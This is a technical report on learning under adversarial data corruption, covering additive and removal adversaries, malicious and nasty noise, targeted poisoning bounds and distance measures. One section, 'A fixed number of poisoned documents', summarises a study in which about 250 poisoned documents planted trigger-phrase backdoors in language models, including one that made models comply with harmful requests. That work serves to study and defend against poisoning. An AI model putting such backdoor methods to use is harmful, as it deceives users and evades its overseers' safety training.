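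Each invented piece is as large as the part the remover would have deleted, so the budget grows to kη. With k = 2 in the example, the adversary adds 640 points to 30,720, a budget of 1/48. The forced error is still more than ¼, which is 12 times the budget. The condition on the remover's budget is η < 1/(2k), and 1/96 satisfies it easily. (The theorem as printed has η < 2/k, but the proof uses the stricter condition.)

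Increasing k raises the guaranteed probability that the learner fails, but it also raises the budget. With k = 1, the adversary tosses a coin to decide which kind of piece to add. The distance is at most 5/8, so the learner fails with probability at least 3/16, and the budget doesn't increase. This would already give a universal adversary, because the confusion theorem applies with any bound below 1. With k = 7, the learner fails with probability at least 3/8, but the budget is 7/96, or 0.073, and the forced error of ¼ is only slightly more than three times the budget.

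### What the additive adversary has to know

The remover needs to know only the format of identifying points. To invent a piece, the universal additive adversary must know the class, the target p and the meta-distribution Q, and must be able to draw from the conditional distributions of samples with a given core. It doesn't need to know whether the actual sample came from p or from a member of Q.

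The adversary's rule uses a different p and Q for each sample size. This is allowed because an adaptive adversary sees the sample and can count its points. But the adversary is then prepared only for particular targets, and a learner may still do well on the others. The construction doesn't specify what to add if the sample could not have come from p or any member of Q.

This is enough for lower bounds, because learnability requires success on every target. To judge real attacks, we would need to know how many targets the adversary can spoil and how hard the additions are to compute, which the theorem doesn't address.

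### Errors that shrink more slowly than the budget

The confusion theorem also applies when the permitted error is f(η) instead of αη, for any continuous, increasing function f with f(0) = 0. Lechner and colleagues use this to prove that, for every such f, some learnable class has no learner that achieves an error of f(η) + ε against adaptive additions. They prove the same for adaptive removals, and universal adversaries exist in both cases.

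The class is again C_g, with a function g that depends on f. For each j, η_j is a budget small enough that f(η_j) is below 1/(16j), and g(j) is at least 32/η_j. The remover's budget of 32/g(j) is then at most η_j, so the permitted error is below 1/(16j), while the forced error is about 1/(4j). The universal additive adversary has twice the budget, so the same bound must hold for f(2η_j). The printed proof omits this factor of 2, but a faster-growing g corrects this.

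The error bound f(η) = √η already fails for the example class. At a budget of 1/48, it permits an error of 0.144, but the additive adversary with k = 2 forces an error above 0.25. Functions that fall more slowly as η approaches 0 need a larger g. For f(η) = 1/(1 + ln(1/η)), g(j) has to grow exponentially in j, so the bound on the number of clean draws, ln(1/δ) · g(1/ε), grows exponentially in 1/ε.

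The theorem provides a class for each f. Lechner and colleagues leave open, for adaptive additions, adaptive removals and oblivious removals, whether a single class fails for every f. With such a class, even the smallest budget would reduce accuracy by a fixed amount, at least for a learner that knows the budget, because if the unavoidable error went to zero with the budget, some f would lie above it.

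No C_g has this property. Suppose the learner knows that the adversary can add a fraction η of the clean sample, with η below 1/3. The learner ignores every identifying point that makes up less than 1.5η of the sample it receives, and outputs the common point if none is left. The adversary can't add enough copies of a false identifying point to reach this threshold. With enough data, a true one reaches it whenever 1/g(j) is above 2η. For all other targets, the learner's error is at most 1/j, and the smallest such j grows as η shrinks.

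With g(j) = 3,072j², the error is then at most √(6,144η), or about 78√η, so this class rules out an error of √η but not this larger one. A class that fails for every f would need a different construction, since identifying points that are more common than the budget always reach the learner.

### How much depends on the class

Lechner and colleagues write in a lay summary that additions can "gravely hurt the learning process" when the adversary knows the sample. They limit this claim to "some situations" and prove it for only one learnable class, C_g. The harm can be large, since a budget of about 0.02 can cause an error of ¼, but it requires a class with two unusual features. A few points must be enough to identify a target, and every sample must have a false target that fits nearly all of it but is far from the true one.

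Many classes don't have these features. Suppose that, for any desired accuracy, the learner can list finitely many candidates before seeing any data, such that every target is close to one of them. The events that separate the candidates are then fixed in advance too. An adaptive adversary with budget η can change the share of the sample in each event by at most η, however much it knows, so hypothesis selection still gets within about 2η of the target, plus small terms.

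Gaussians with known variance and arbitrary mean have no such finite list, but the median still estimates their mean robustly. If an adversary adds ηm points, all on one side, the median moves past about ηm/2 clean points, whether or not the adversary has seen the sample.

The class also needs an unbounded domain. If there are only finitely many outcomes, a finite list of candidates always exists, so adaptive additions can make learning harder but not impossible. In the example, the adversary runs out of decoys because each identifying point corresponds to one set, so if outcomes fit into 64 bits, at most 2^64 sets can have one. A given half of B contains all of 100 random elements of B with probability 2^(−100), and exactly 99 of them with probability 100 · 2^(−100). The chance that any of 2^64 halves contains at least 99 of them is therefore below 0.00000001.

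At that point the learner hasn't begun to benefit from identifying points, since it needs about 9,200 clean draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one when j = 1. The adversary could keep finding decoys that are halves of B only if the number of sets with identifying points doubled with almost every additional draw. The number of draws for which the trick works therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. This agrees with Blanc and Valiant's general conversion from oblivious to adaptive robustness, which requires a sample size that depends on the same logarithm and gives no finite sample size for additions on an infinite domain.

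## Learning a labelling function from corrupted examples

Someone who trains a spam filter needs to know only which label each email should get, not how often each possible email occurs. Learning a labelling function is therefore much more resistant to an adversary than learning a distribution.

In supervised learning, the target is a function c that labels every input 0 or 1, for example 0 for "not spam" and 1 for "spam". The learner receives labelled examples (x, c(x)), with each x drawn from a distribution D, and outputs a hypothesis h, which is also a labelling function. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a fresh input x from D. The learner is given a class C that contains c. In the distribution-free setting, it is not given D, and the same learner must succeed for every D.

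This error is again a TV distance. Let D_c be the distribution of the pair (x, c(x)) when x is drawn from D. If two functions c and c′ disagree on inputs with total probability t, then the TV distance between D_c and D_c′ is exactly t, because the two distributions give the same probabilities to examples on which the functions agree and have no other examples in common. Unlike in distribution learning, the learner has to find c but not D. c may be easy to learn even if no learner can estimate D from a fixed number of draws, as when D is uniform on an unknown finite set of whole numbers.

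Learnability depends on how freely the functions in C can label inputs, which the VC dimension measures. Functions that assign 1 to numbers at or above some threshold and 0 to the rest have VC dimension 1, since they can give a single number either label but can't give a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. Functions that assign 1 to numbers in an interval and 0 to the rest have VC dimension 2, since they can't give three increasing numbers the labels 1, 0, 1. For a class of VC dimension d, the one-inclusion graph algorithm of David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth has an expected error of at most d/(n + 1) after n clean examples.

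### Random and chosen corruptions

Under malicious noise, an adversary controls each example with probability η and may replace it with any input and any label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assume that the adversary knows the target, D and the learner's internal state, but not future draws. They argue for a worst-case model because errors in a real system, such as those from hardware failures, may be rare but still corrupt the data unpredictably.

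A malicious adversary can replace only a random fraction of the examples, about η, so it can't choose to destroy the most informative ones. The model is therefore close to one in which the adversary only adds examples. About (1 − η)m of the m examples stay clean, and the adversary supplies the rest.

Nasty noise is adaptive replacement. In *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), the adversary sees all m clean examples before choosing which ones to replace. The number of replacements follows the same binomial distribution as under malicious noise, with mean ηm.

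Random label noise is far milder than adversarial corruption. If each label flips independently with the same probability below ½, the correct label remains the more frequent one for every input, and the learner can reach any desired accuracy with enough data.

### Two functions behind the same examples

Suppose c₁ and c₂ agree on an input v but disagree on an input u, which c₁ labels 1 and c₂ labels 0. Let D return u with probability t and v otherwise. Whenever a malicious adversary gets hold of an example, it returns u with the wrong label. The learner then sees these probabilities:

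| Example | Target c₁ | Target c₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u labelled 1 | (1 − η)t | η |
| u labelled 0 | η | (1 − η)t |
| v, correctly labelled | (1 − η)(1 − t) | (1 − η)(1 − t) |

The two columns are equal when (1 − η)t = η, so t = η/(1 − η). This is the same limit as for an oblivious adversary that adds points. At η = 0.1, the input u has probability 1/9, and it appears with each label in a tenth of all examples. Whichever label h gives u, h has error 1/9, or about 0.111, for one of the two targets.

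In distribution learning, an answer halfway between the two targets would halve this error. But a labelling function must label u either 0 or 1, so the learner's error can be as large as the full distance between the targets.

Kearns and Li state the result as a bound on the noise rate η. A learner can guarantee an error below ε only if η is less than ε/(1 + ε), so for an error of 0.1, the noise rate has to stay below 0.091. Their version has separate sources of positive and negative examples and measures the error on each, so it needs four inputs instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. A higher noise rate doesn't help the learner, because the adversary can return correct examples part of the time.

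A nasty adversary can hide a larger disagreement. It relabels half of the examples of u, which requires a budget of t/2, so it can hide any disagreement t up to 2η, the limit for replacement. At η = 0.1, the input u can have probability 0.2, and a learner that picks one label for u has an error of 0.2 on one of the targets.

Both limits assume that the learner receives positive and negative examples. Kearns and Li show that a learner with only positive examples can tolerate much less noise. Suppose each input consists of n yes/no attributes, and the target is "attribute j is yes" for an unknown j. In most positive examples, every attribute is yes. With probability ε, exactly one attribute is no, and it is equally likely to be any attribute except j. The adversary adds inputs in which only attribute j is no.

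All n attributes look alike once the false examples are as frequent as each kind of true exception. This takes a noise rate of only about ε/(n − 1), which is about 0.001 for 100 attributes and ε = 0.1. The effect of the false examples here depends on their number relative to the number of true examples of the rare kind they imitate.

### Choosing the function with the fewest disagreements

A simple learner matches both limits when it is given positive and negative examples. It outputs the function in C that disagrees with the fewest examples in the sample.

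If a malicious adversary controls 100 of 1,000 examples, the target c disagrees with at most those 100, so the chosen function also disagrees with at most 100 examples. Even if all the examples it disagrees with are clean, it mislabels at most 100 of the 900 clean examples, or 1/9.

If the adversary is nasty, the chosen function again disagrees with at most 100 examples in the altered sample. Restoring the 100 replaced examples adds at most 100 more disagreements, so the function mislabels at most 200 of the original 1,000 examples, which is a fraction of 2η.

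These are shares of a sample, but the learner needs a bound on the probability of an error. If C has VC dimension d, order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² clean examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the error of every function in C is at most ε above the share of clean examples it mislabels. The bound holds for all the functions at once, so it doesn't matter which function the adversary steers the learner towards, or how much the adversary knew when it chose its replacements.

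A finite VC dimension also rules out decoys like those for C_g, because a function that agrees with c on nearly all of a large clean sample is close to c.

So if running time doesn't matter, noise never makes a learnable class of functions unlearnable. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a class is learnable to an error of order η under either kind of noise exactly when it is learnable from clean examples, that is, when its VC dimension is finite. The paper contrasts this with the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues that removing examples can make a learnable class of distributions unlearnable.

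Noise can still raise the number of examples a learner needs, especially near the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, an early version of a 1999 paper by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, considers a malicious noise rate that is Δ below ε/(1 + ε). To reach accuracy ε, a learner then needs at least order

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.08, the two terms are about 840 and 92d. At η = 0.09 they are 121,000 and 1,100d.

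The first term comes from having to tell the two labels of u apart. If u has probability ε, an example shows u with its true label with probability (1 − η)ε and with the false label with probability η. These probabilities differ by (1 + ε)Δ. After m examples, the two counts differ by about mΔ on average, while chance fluctuations are of order √(mε). The difference exceeds the fluctuations once m is larger than about ε/Δ².

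### Predictions with a coin

The construction with u and v is so damaging because the learner has to commit to one label for u. A learner allowed to randomise can flip a fair coin each time it labels u. It is then wrong on u half the time, whichever function is the target, so its error is t/2. Against malicious noise, this error is half of η/(1 − η), or about 0.056 at η = 0.1.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no randomised learner can achieve an error below ½ · η/(1 − η). They could approach this bound only with samples larger than the domain, which allow the learner to memorise labels. With a sample size proportional to the VC dimension, they achieved an error of 6/7 · η/(1 − η), and they asked whether a reasonable sample size could reduce the factor to ½.

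*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* shows that order d/ε² examples are enough for an error of ½ · η/(1 − η) + ε. The learner mixes majority votes of up to seven functions from C. It finds them with about 1/ε calls to a procedure that minimises disagreements, so it is efficient whenever that procedure is. Mixing functions from C directly isn't enough to reach the limit for some classes, including some of VC dimension 1.

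The same paper gives the best possible errors for other adversaries:

| What the adversary does | One fixed label per input | Random labels allowed | Both at η = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
| Nasty noise, D unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 0.2 and 0.15 |
| Nasty noise, D known | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Changes labels only | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 |

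The surprising value is 3η/2, because a coin toss for u would suggest η. The adversary can do better by using its budget twice, to remove true examples and to replace them with false ones.

For example, suppose the label of an input y is unknown, and 1,000 other inputs are all labelled 0 except one. Both y and the exception have probability close to 0.1, and the other 999 inputs share the remaining probability. The adversary changes nearly every example of the exception into an example of y with the wrong label. It relabels the few that remain as 0, so that the exception occurs as often as each of the other 999 inputs and appears to share their label.

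The learner now sees y equally often with both labels, and guessing its label at random adds 0.05 to the expected error. The learner also can't find the exception among 1,000 inputs that look the same, so it does best to label them all 0, which adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.15. A malicious adversary couldn't do this, because it can't choose to remove the exception.

If the learner knew D, it would notice that an input which should make up a tenth of the sample had almost vanished, and it would know that this input was the exception. In general, knowing D lowers the limit from 3η/2 to η. A clean sample of unlabelled inputs can replace full knowledge of D.

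These gains matter more when single inputs have large probabilities. If none does, the learner can toss the coin for each input in advance and record the results as fixed labels, with about the same error. The higher limits for fixed labels therefore apply only to data in which some inputs keep recurring, and a learner can often memorise the labels of those inputs.

### What efficient learners can withstand

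Minimising disagreements can take far too long. With 100 yes/no attributes, there are about 5 × 10^47 rules of the form "attribute 3 is yes and attribute 8 is no", since a rule can require each attribute to be yes, require it to be no, or leave it out. Kearns and Li give evidence that no shortcut exists for this class. Their evidence is that an efficient learner that outputs such rules and approaches the optimal noise rate would also improve the best known approximation for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

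Blanc, Huang and colleagues therefore ask how the two kinds of noise compare when the learner has to run in polynomial time. In the distribution-free setting they are nearly equivalent. If an efficient learner has an error of at most ε under malicious noise of rate η, there is also an efficient learner whose error under nasty noise of the same rate is at most

1.01 (ε(1 − η) + η)

For η = 0.05 and ε = 0.06, that is about 0.108.

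The proof uses total variation to define oblivious replacement, a noise model halfway between the two. In this model, the adversary can replace the distribution D_c of clean examples with any distribution within TV distance η of it. By the coupling form of TV, a clean example and an altered one can be drawn jointly so that they agree except on an event of probability η. Outside this event, the learner sees correctly labelled inputs from a different distribution D′, which is what remains of D after the adversary removes a share η.

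Because the learner is distribution-free, it works for D′ as well as for D. Draws that fall within the event are added false examples, which a learner that tolerates malicious noise can handle. The learner's error is at most ε on D′, which makes up 1 − η of D. It could be wrong everywhere on the removed part, which adds at most η to its error on D.

This step fails for distribution learning because an adversary who removes the identifying points from a target in C_g leaves a distribution outside the class, where a learner for the class has no guarantee. Removing examples of c, by contrast, only changes the frequencies of the examples, and a distribution-free learner must work for any frequencies.

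The last step of the proof extends the result from this oblivious adversary to the nasty one, using Blanc and Valiant's theorem that a learner can weaken an adaptive adversary by working on a random subsample. This leaves the probability of failure too large. The usual remedy is to train on several parts of the data and test the results on another. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that this can fail against an adversary that sees all the parts, and they construct a remedy that works.

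### When the learner relies on one distribution

The equivalence does not hold if the learner only has to succeed for one fixed D. Cryptographers generally believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they do, then for any ratio r, however large, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under the uniform distribution with malicious noise of rate η. With nasty noise of rate η/r, no efficient learner reaches even 51 per cent accuracy on the same class and distribution.

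Each function in the class has two parts. On some inputs, its labels spell out a codeword that contains few 1s, with every bit repeated many times. On the others, its labels look random to anyone without a secret key. The learner can compute this key from the codeword and a short extra string by trying every possible string.

A malicious adversary can add examples with the wrong label for a bit but can't remove the correctly labelled ones, so the learner sees contradictory labels and knows that the bit is in doubt. An error-correcting code can handle many such bits, which lets the learner recover a short list of possible codewords and test the corresponding keys on the other inputs. A nasty adversary changes every 1 to a 0, which requires few changes because there are so few 1s. All functions in the class then show the same string of 0s, and the learner gets no information about the key.

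The advantage over malicious noise depends on whether the learner uses contradictions. Many algorithms ignore them, in the sense that adding both (x, 0) and (x, 1) to the sample doesn't change their output. For instance, the two examples cancel out in algorithms that rely only on estimated correlations between the labels and functions of the input.

An adversary that can only add examples can effectively delete one against such an algorithm by adding the same input with the opposite label. Replacing an example then takes two additions, one to cancel the true example and one to insert the false one. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise of rate η can be turned into an efficient learner for any nasty noise rate below η/2, on the same D. The factor of two cannot be improved if one-way functions exist.

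They call the class that gives the large separation artificial and leave open whether contradictory examples help for any natural class. The theorem shows that no general conversion exists for a fixed D, but we can infer little from it about how learners would perform on ordinary problems.

### An attack on one prediction

So far the adversary has tried to raise the average error. A spammer may care about only one email, and may choose which training examples to replace after deciding which email to send. In this setting, the attacker sees a randomly drawn clean sample and test input, then replaces up to a share η of the sample. The targeted risk is the probability that the attacker can make the prediction for this input wrong. The attacker can choose a new set of replacements, up to the full share η, for every test input.

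A learner called Stable Partition and Vote keeps this risk to order ηd, where d is the VC dimension. It works as follows:

1. Divide the n examples into about 7ηn blocks of roughly 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train a separate function on each block.
3. Label the test input by majority vote.

The attacker can alter at most ηn examples, so it can reach at most about one block in seven, or one in six at worst after rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the functions from clean blocks would have been wrong about the test input, fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the majority is right.

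By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the functions would have been wrong is at most six times the expected error of a single function. If each function comes from the one-inclusion graph algorithm, that error is at most 7ηd, so the risk is at most 42ηd. With 100,000 examples, of which the attacker controls ten, and d = 10, there are 70 blocks of about 1,430 examples and the risk is at most 0.042.

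The vote isn't necessarily in the class. For halfspaces, which label the two sides of a flat boundary differently, a variant of the method that must output a halfspace has a risk of order ηd³.

No learner can avoid the factor d. Suppose the class can label a set of d inputs in every way, each input but one has probability η/2, and the labels are chosen at random. An input with probability η/2 appears about ηn/2 times in the sample, and at most ηn times with probability at least one half. In that case the attacker can relabel every copy of it. The rest of the sample contains no information about its label, so the attacker has at least an even chance of causing an error.

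The test input is one of the rare ones with probability η(d − 1)/2, so the risk grows with d. The full calculation gives a lower bound of min(ηd/32, 1/100) for every sample size of at least 1/η. The constants 1/32 and 42 are far apart, but the dependence on η and d is settled.

An ordinary nasty adversary must divide its budget among the rare inputs and can relabel all copies of about two of them, so the average error it causes stays at 2η for any d. The targeted attacker needs only enough budget to relabel one, because it knows which input the learner will be tested on.

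In the agnostic case, the class may contain no function that fits the clean data perfectly, and the best one has error OPT. The vote then has risk at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order ηd. The constant can't be reduced to 1. An example is a single input whose label is a coin toss. A deterministic learner has to predict 0 or 1 from the earlier tosses, and at some heads probability it predicts 1 with probability 1/2 over the draw of the sample.

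Nearly every sample is then close to one that leads to the opposite prediction. With 10,000 tosses, the attacker can get the prediction it wants in all but about 1 in 10,000 samples by changing at most 315 tosses, about 3 per cent. It sees the test label and steers the learner towards the other one, so the learner is almost always wrong. The best fixed prediction would have been wrong at most half the time, so the targeted risk is about 2 OPT or more. This holds even though the share of tosses the attacker must change shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

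### A fixed number of poisoned documents

These theorems all state the adversary's budget as a share of the data. Researchers have tested whether this share determines the effect of corruption on large language models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, this behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, with three runs for each combination of settings.

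The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the text, which for the largest model would be about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contain.

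Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, including one from OpenAI that they could access only through its public interface. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

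The paper acknowledges limits to this evidence. The backdoors were simple, and a more complex behaviour might take more documents to plant. Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor in some experiments, but none tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the same number of documents would be enough for much larger models is an extrapolation.

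The result doesn't contradict the theorems, in which a smaller share of corrupted examples does less damage, because the theorems are about errors on inputs drawn from D, and clean text practically never contains the trigger. A model that fails only when the trigger is present has almost no additional error under D, and Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models behaved normally without it. Even the targeted risk assumes that the test input comes from D, whereas an attacker with a backdoor also supplies the input.

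The lower bound for targeted attacks suggests why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. To control the label of an input, the attacker has to outweigh the clean examples of that input, but not the rest of the sample. If a trigger occurs in no clean document, the poisoned documents are the only evidence about what should follow it, however much other text there is. This is only an analogy, since training a language model doesn't select from a class of known VC dimension, and it doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

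For inputs that do come from D, the theory suggests that more clean data should help against a fixed number of false examples. If the attacker controls k of n examples, the bound for Stable Partition and Vote is 42kd/n, which falls as n grows. This protection comes from keeping the blocks separate, so each false example can affect only one of them. To withstand 250 poisoned documents this way, someone would have to train about 1,750 language models and let them vote. If the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in the study were divided among them, each would see about 150 million.

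## Distances other than total variation

So far, this report has used TV to measure the learner's error, the adversary's budget and the difference between sample laws. TV between sample laws is hard to calculate, so proofs often use Hellinger distance or chi-square divergence and convert the result to TV at the end. A TV budget depends on how many points the adversary alters but not on how far they move. Wasserstein distance takes the movement into account.

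### Hellinger distance and independent draws

Calculating TV(p^m, q^m) directly requires adding up differences over every possible sample. With three outcomes and ten draws, there are already 59,049 of them.

Hellinger distance avoids this sum. It starts from the affinity of two distributions,

aff(p, q) = Σ √(p(x) q(x))

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. The affinity is 1 if p and q are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. The squared Hellinger distance is H²(p, q) = 1 − aff(p, q), which equals ½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))². Because the probability of a sample of independent draws is a product, the affinities multiply:

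aff(p^m, q^m) = aff(p, q)^m

Two inequalities lead back to TV:

1 − aff(p, q) ≤ TV(p, q) ≤ √(1 − aff(p, q)²)

The first inequality holds because the overlap of p and q is the sum of min(p(x), q(x)), and the smaller of two nonnegative numbers is at most the square root of their product. The second follows from writing |p − q| as |√p − √q| · (√p + √q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

For N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1), the affinity is exp(−μ²/8). After m draws, therefore,

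1 − exp(−mμ²/8) ≤ TV(p^m, q^m) ≤ √(1 − exp(−mμ²/4))

Suppose μ = 0.1, a fair coin decides between the two Gaussians, and the learner must guess the right one with probability 0.95. This requires a total variation distance of at least 0.9 between the sample laws. The upper bound stays below 0.9 up to m = 664, so the learner needs more than 664 samples. The lower bound reaches 0.9 at m = 1,843, so 1,843 samples are enough. The exact formula for Gaussians gives a minimum of 1,083.

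| Calculation | Certainly too few draws | Certainly enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the TV distance of one draw | 56 | 3,768 |
| From Hellinger distance | 664 | 1,843 |
| Exact | 1,082 | 1,083 |

The first row uses the general bounds on TV(p^m, q^m) from the discussion of manipulated samples, with a distance of 0.04 for one draw. Its range is wide because pairs of distributions at that distance can require very different numbers of draws. Suppose that with probability 0.04, q returns an outcome that p never produces, and that q otherwise behaves like p. The distance for one draw is again 0.04, but 57 draws are enough, since one of them will probably show that outcome. Hellinger distance distinguishes this pair from the Gaussians, since H² is 0.02 for this pair and 0.00125 for the Gaussians. The number of draws needed is of order 1/H².

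The same calculation works for data that an oblivious adversary has altered, with the altered distributions in place of p and q. It can fail against an adaptive adversary, because such an adversary can make the draws depend on one another.

### Chi-square divergence and random targets

Draws from a randomly chosen target are not independent either, because they all come from the same unknown q. Confusion proofs need the distance between p^m and such a mixture, |Q|^m. Chi-square divergence is well suited to this:

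χ²(q, p) = Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x) = Σ q(x)²/p(x) − 1

By Cauchy–Schwarz, TV(p, q) ≤ ½ √χ²(q, p). If q is a mixture, its square is an average over pairs of targets. For each pair the draws are independent again, so the sum over samples becomes a power:

1 + χ²(|Q|^m, p^m) = average over q and q′ of (Σ q(x) q′(x)/p(x))^m

Here q and q′ are independent draws from Q, so we only need to work out how much two random targets overlap.

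In the birthday example, p is uniform on 1,000,000 points and each q is uniform on a random half. The sum in brackets is then four times the share of points that two random halves have in common. This sum averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001. For m = 100, the average of its 100th power is about 1.005, so the TV distance is at most 0.035. For m = 1,000, the bound is 0.40. The exact distances were 0.005 and 0.24, so the bound is loose, but it requires no analysis of repeated points.

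Two distributions can be hard to tell apart even when the χ² between them is large. For example, χ²(q, p) is infinite whenever q gives positive probability, however small, to an outcome that p never produces.

### Counting how far points move

The coupling form of TV charges 1 for every pair (X, Y) in which X and Y differ. Wasserstein distance charges the distance between them:

W₁(p, q) = smallest average of ‖X − Y‖ over all couplings of p and q

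The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn p into q, and it has the same units as the data. The table shows three changes to a sample of 1,000 draws from N(0, 1).

| Change | TV | W₁ | Effect on the mean | Effect on the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point moves by 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | rises by 1 | rises by about 1,000 |
| Two points move by 50 in opposite directions | 0.002 | 0.1 | none | rises by about 5 |
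| Every point moves by 0.1 to the right | 1 | 0.1 | rises by 0.1 | none |

A TV budget of 0.01 allows the first two changes but not the third, while a Wasserstein budget of 0.1 allows the last two but not the first. The second change is an example from *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024), and it does more damage as the sample grows. In a sample of n points, an adversary with Wasserstein budget ρ can move two of them by ρn/2 each, which raises the variance by about ρ²n/2.

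The contrast can be smaller for distributions than for samples. To turn N(0, 1) into N(0.1, 1), an oblivious adversary can shift everything by 0.1 or move 4 per cent of the probability by 2.5 on average. Averaged over all the probability, the distance moved is 0.1 either way. The TV distance is small only because the two bell curves overlap. If the data were whole numbers, a shift of 0.1 would leave the two distributions with no outcomes in common, and the TV distance would be 1.

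Blanc and colleagues allow the adversary's budget to be measured by any cost function between distributions, and the choice determines which manipulations are possible. Suppose the adversary may turn p into any q with χ²(q, p) ≤ c. It can't add outcomes that p never produces, because the divergence would be infinite. But removing a fraction η of p produces a divergence of at most η/(1 − η), so small deletions need only a small budget. In the class C_g with g(j) = j² and j = 10, erasing the identifying point produces a divergence of 0.0101. A chi-square budget would therefore rule out fake identifying points but would not make C_g robustly learnable.

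### Learning under a Wasserstein budget

If the adversary can move points by ρ on average, it can change the mean by at most ρ. The ordinary average therefore works, so Zhu and colleagues call mean estimation trivial under this budget.

Learning the whole distribution is just as simple if the error is also measured in W₁. The learner can output the empirical distribution of the altered sample, without needing a class of distributions to choose from. By the triangle inequality, its error is at most ρ plus the W₁ distance between the clean sample and its source, and that distance goes to zero as the sample grows if the source has a finite mean.

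Measuring the error by W₁ also removes the obstacle in C_g, at least on a bounded domain. Suppose all the outcomes in C_g are placed at different points of the interval from 0 to 1, and an oblivious adversary replaces a fraction η of the probability. The altered distribution is then within η of the target in W₁, because no mass can move further than 1. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error adds at most 0.005 on average. This guarantee is of little use for finding the set B, since the elements of very different sets can lie close together on the interval.

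If the adversary's budget is measured in Wasserstein distance but the learner's error is measured in TV, a small budget can cause a large error. For example, the uniform distribution on the circle and the density with n ripples are 0.318 apart in TV for every n, but their Wasserstein distance is only 2/(πn), because mass only has to move from each crest to the nearest trough. An adversary can turn either one into their average with a budget of half that distance. For n = 50 this budget is 0.0064 radians, and every learner has a TV error of at least 0.159, or 25 times the budget, for one of the two targets. This ratio grows without limit as n increases.

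### Resilience for small movements

Variances are harder to protect from manipulation than means, as in the example of the two points that move in opposite directions. Limiting how much an adversary can distort the variance requires some assumption about the clean data.

When the adversary's budget is measured in total variation, Zhu and colleagues assumed resilience, meaning that deleting a small fraction of the points barely moves the mean. To extend this assumption to other distances, they needed a way of moving points that, like deletion, can't create outliers.

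Deleting a tail of a distribution has the same effect on the mean as moving the tail to the new mean. A "friendly perturbation" generalises this. For a quantity f(x), such as x², it moves points by at most ρ on average, and each point's value of f may only move towards the new average of f, never past it. If two distributions are within Wasserstein distance ρ, some distribution is a friendly perturbation of both. If such perturbations change the average of f by at most s for every member of a class, the averages of f for two members within distance ρ differ by at most 2s. This bounds the modulus of continuity, and therefore the error of the minimum distance rule.

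For second moments, Zhu and colleagues assume that the fourth moment is at most σ⁴ in every direction. The unavoidable error is then of order σ^(4/3) ρ^(2/3) for small ρ. An example with a single distant cluster, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.001, explains the exponent of ρ. A cluster with probability 0.0001 at distance 10 from the centre contributes 0.0001 × 10⁴ = 1 to the fourth moment, the maximum allowed. Moving it to the centre lowers the second moment by 0.01 = ρ^(2/3), and the probability times the distance moved is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, the most that ρ allows. A smaller cluster further out could not change the second moment more without exceeding the fourth-moment limit.

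Finite samples cause a problem here too, because in high dimensions the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. Zhu and colleagues compare the sample and its source only through the averages of simple functions, which are either linear or constant up to a threshold and linear beyond it. This also gives a guarantee for linear regression, which predicts one variable by a weighted sum of others. If the third moments and the weights are bounded, the adversary adds an amount of order √ρ to the squared prediction error when ρ is small.

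### A few outliers and many small errors

Real data can have both problems at once, as when a few faulty records are mixed with measurements from slightly miscalibrated sensors. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) study an adversary that may replace a fraction η of the points and move the others by ρ on average.

They measure the error after projecting the data onto k dimensions, using the largest Wasserstein distance over all such projections. The case k = 1 is about as hard as estimating the mean, and k = d covers the whole d-dimensional distribution. With unlimited data, the best possible error is the sum of ρ and a term that depends on η, k and the tails of the clean distribution. These are the terms, up to constants and factors logarithmic in 1/η:

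| Assumption about the clean data | Term for outliers | At η = 0.01, k = 1 | At η = 0.01, k = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √(kη) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Fourth moment at most 1 as well | √k · η^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.16 |
| Log-concave density (tails at most exponential) | √k · η ln(1/η) | 0.046 | 0.23 |
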